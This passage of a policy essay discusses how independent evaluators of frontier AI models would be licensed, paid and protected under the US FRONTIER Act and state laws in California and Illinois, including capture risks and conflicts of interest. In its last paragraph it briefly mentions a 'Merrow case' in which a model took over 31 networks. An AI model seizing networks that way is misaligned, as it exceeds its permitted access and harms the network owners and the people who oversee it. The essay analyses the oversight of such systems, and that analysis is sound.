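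Supporters argue that private specialists know more and can adapt faster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for using these specialists' expertise while the Commerce Department licenses them and intervenes only against an imminent catastrophe. Under Ball's earlier, voluntary proposal, developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and several private bodies would compete to oversee those developers. He feared that teachers, lawyers, doctors and other professions could lobby a single government regulator to slow a technology that threatened their incomes. He also doubted that Congress would fund such a regulator properly, noting that the office that enforces export controls on chips lacked money despite support from both parties.

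Ball is right that a single regulator is an obvious target for lobbying, and a minister would also find it harder to pressure five evaluators than one. But having five evaluators lets the developer choose among them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get a top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could go to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the real risk. Evaluators may also share the industry's outlook even if no developer pays them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small profession that overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies it examines.

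Ministers keep considerable power under the bill too. The Under Secretary would write the rules for IVOs, license them and revoke their licences on several grounds, including that new technology had made their methods obsolete. A secretary who disliked strict evaluators could appoint an Under Secretary willing to declare their methods obsolete. One useful protection for strict evaluators is that they keep their licences after a model fails if they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. However, the bill also gives evaluators almost complete immunity from lawsuits, which makes the Under Secretary the main check on bad work.

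State laws differ in who, if anyone, licenses AI evaluators and auditors. The original version of California's SB 813 let the elected attorney general designate evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that the version enacted in September 2026 gives this power to the Government Operations Agency. That agency answers to the governor. Illinois requires annual audits of large developers from 2028 but names no body to designate the auditors, who need only be competent and financially independent. Politicians therefore have less control over the auditors in Illinois, and developers have more freedom to choose a lenient one.

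Kalkar and colleagues would have one body license evaluators and a separately governed fund pay them. The fund would collect compulsory fees from developers and choose an evaluator for each job. This would largely solve the problem that undermined credit ratings, where issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated them. It would not remove politics, because somebody must appoint the fund's managers and approve its fees. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a publicly accountable body should approve the budget, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the board that oversees American auditors. Since *Slaughter*, however, a president can probably dismiss the commission's members.

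Many of the people making these proposals have a stake in them. Ball was a fellow of Fathom, whose staff claim in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* to have developed the IVO model. Kalkar and her colleagues work for evaluation organisations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry have complained about "aggressive" auditing and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the bill.

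Ministers would have the least control over an evaluator with no licence and no state powers. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories with access similar to employees'. The company can still revoke such an arrangement, even though ministers cannot. Kalkar and colleagues say disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. A trust fund would give evaluators more security. Meta created one with $130 million for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, though the board still relies on Meta to refill it.

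In the Merrow case, an evaluator of this kind could find that the model took over 31 networks and, if its contract allowed, tell the public, but it could not keep the model off the market. For the United States, the most promising combination may be a body that only tests and reports and a commerce secretary who must publicly answer its findings. Congress could probably protect the body's members from dismissal. The secretary could still choose the steel deal, but only after the test results were published. The weak point is access to models, because a power to compel companies to hand them over might turn the testing body into an agency whose leaders the president can dismiss. Congress might therefore have to make access a condition of selling AI to the government.
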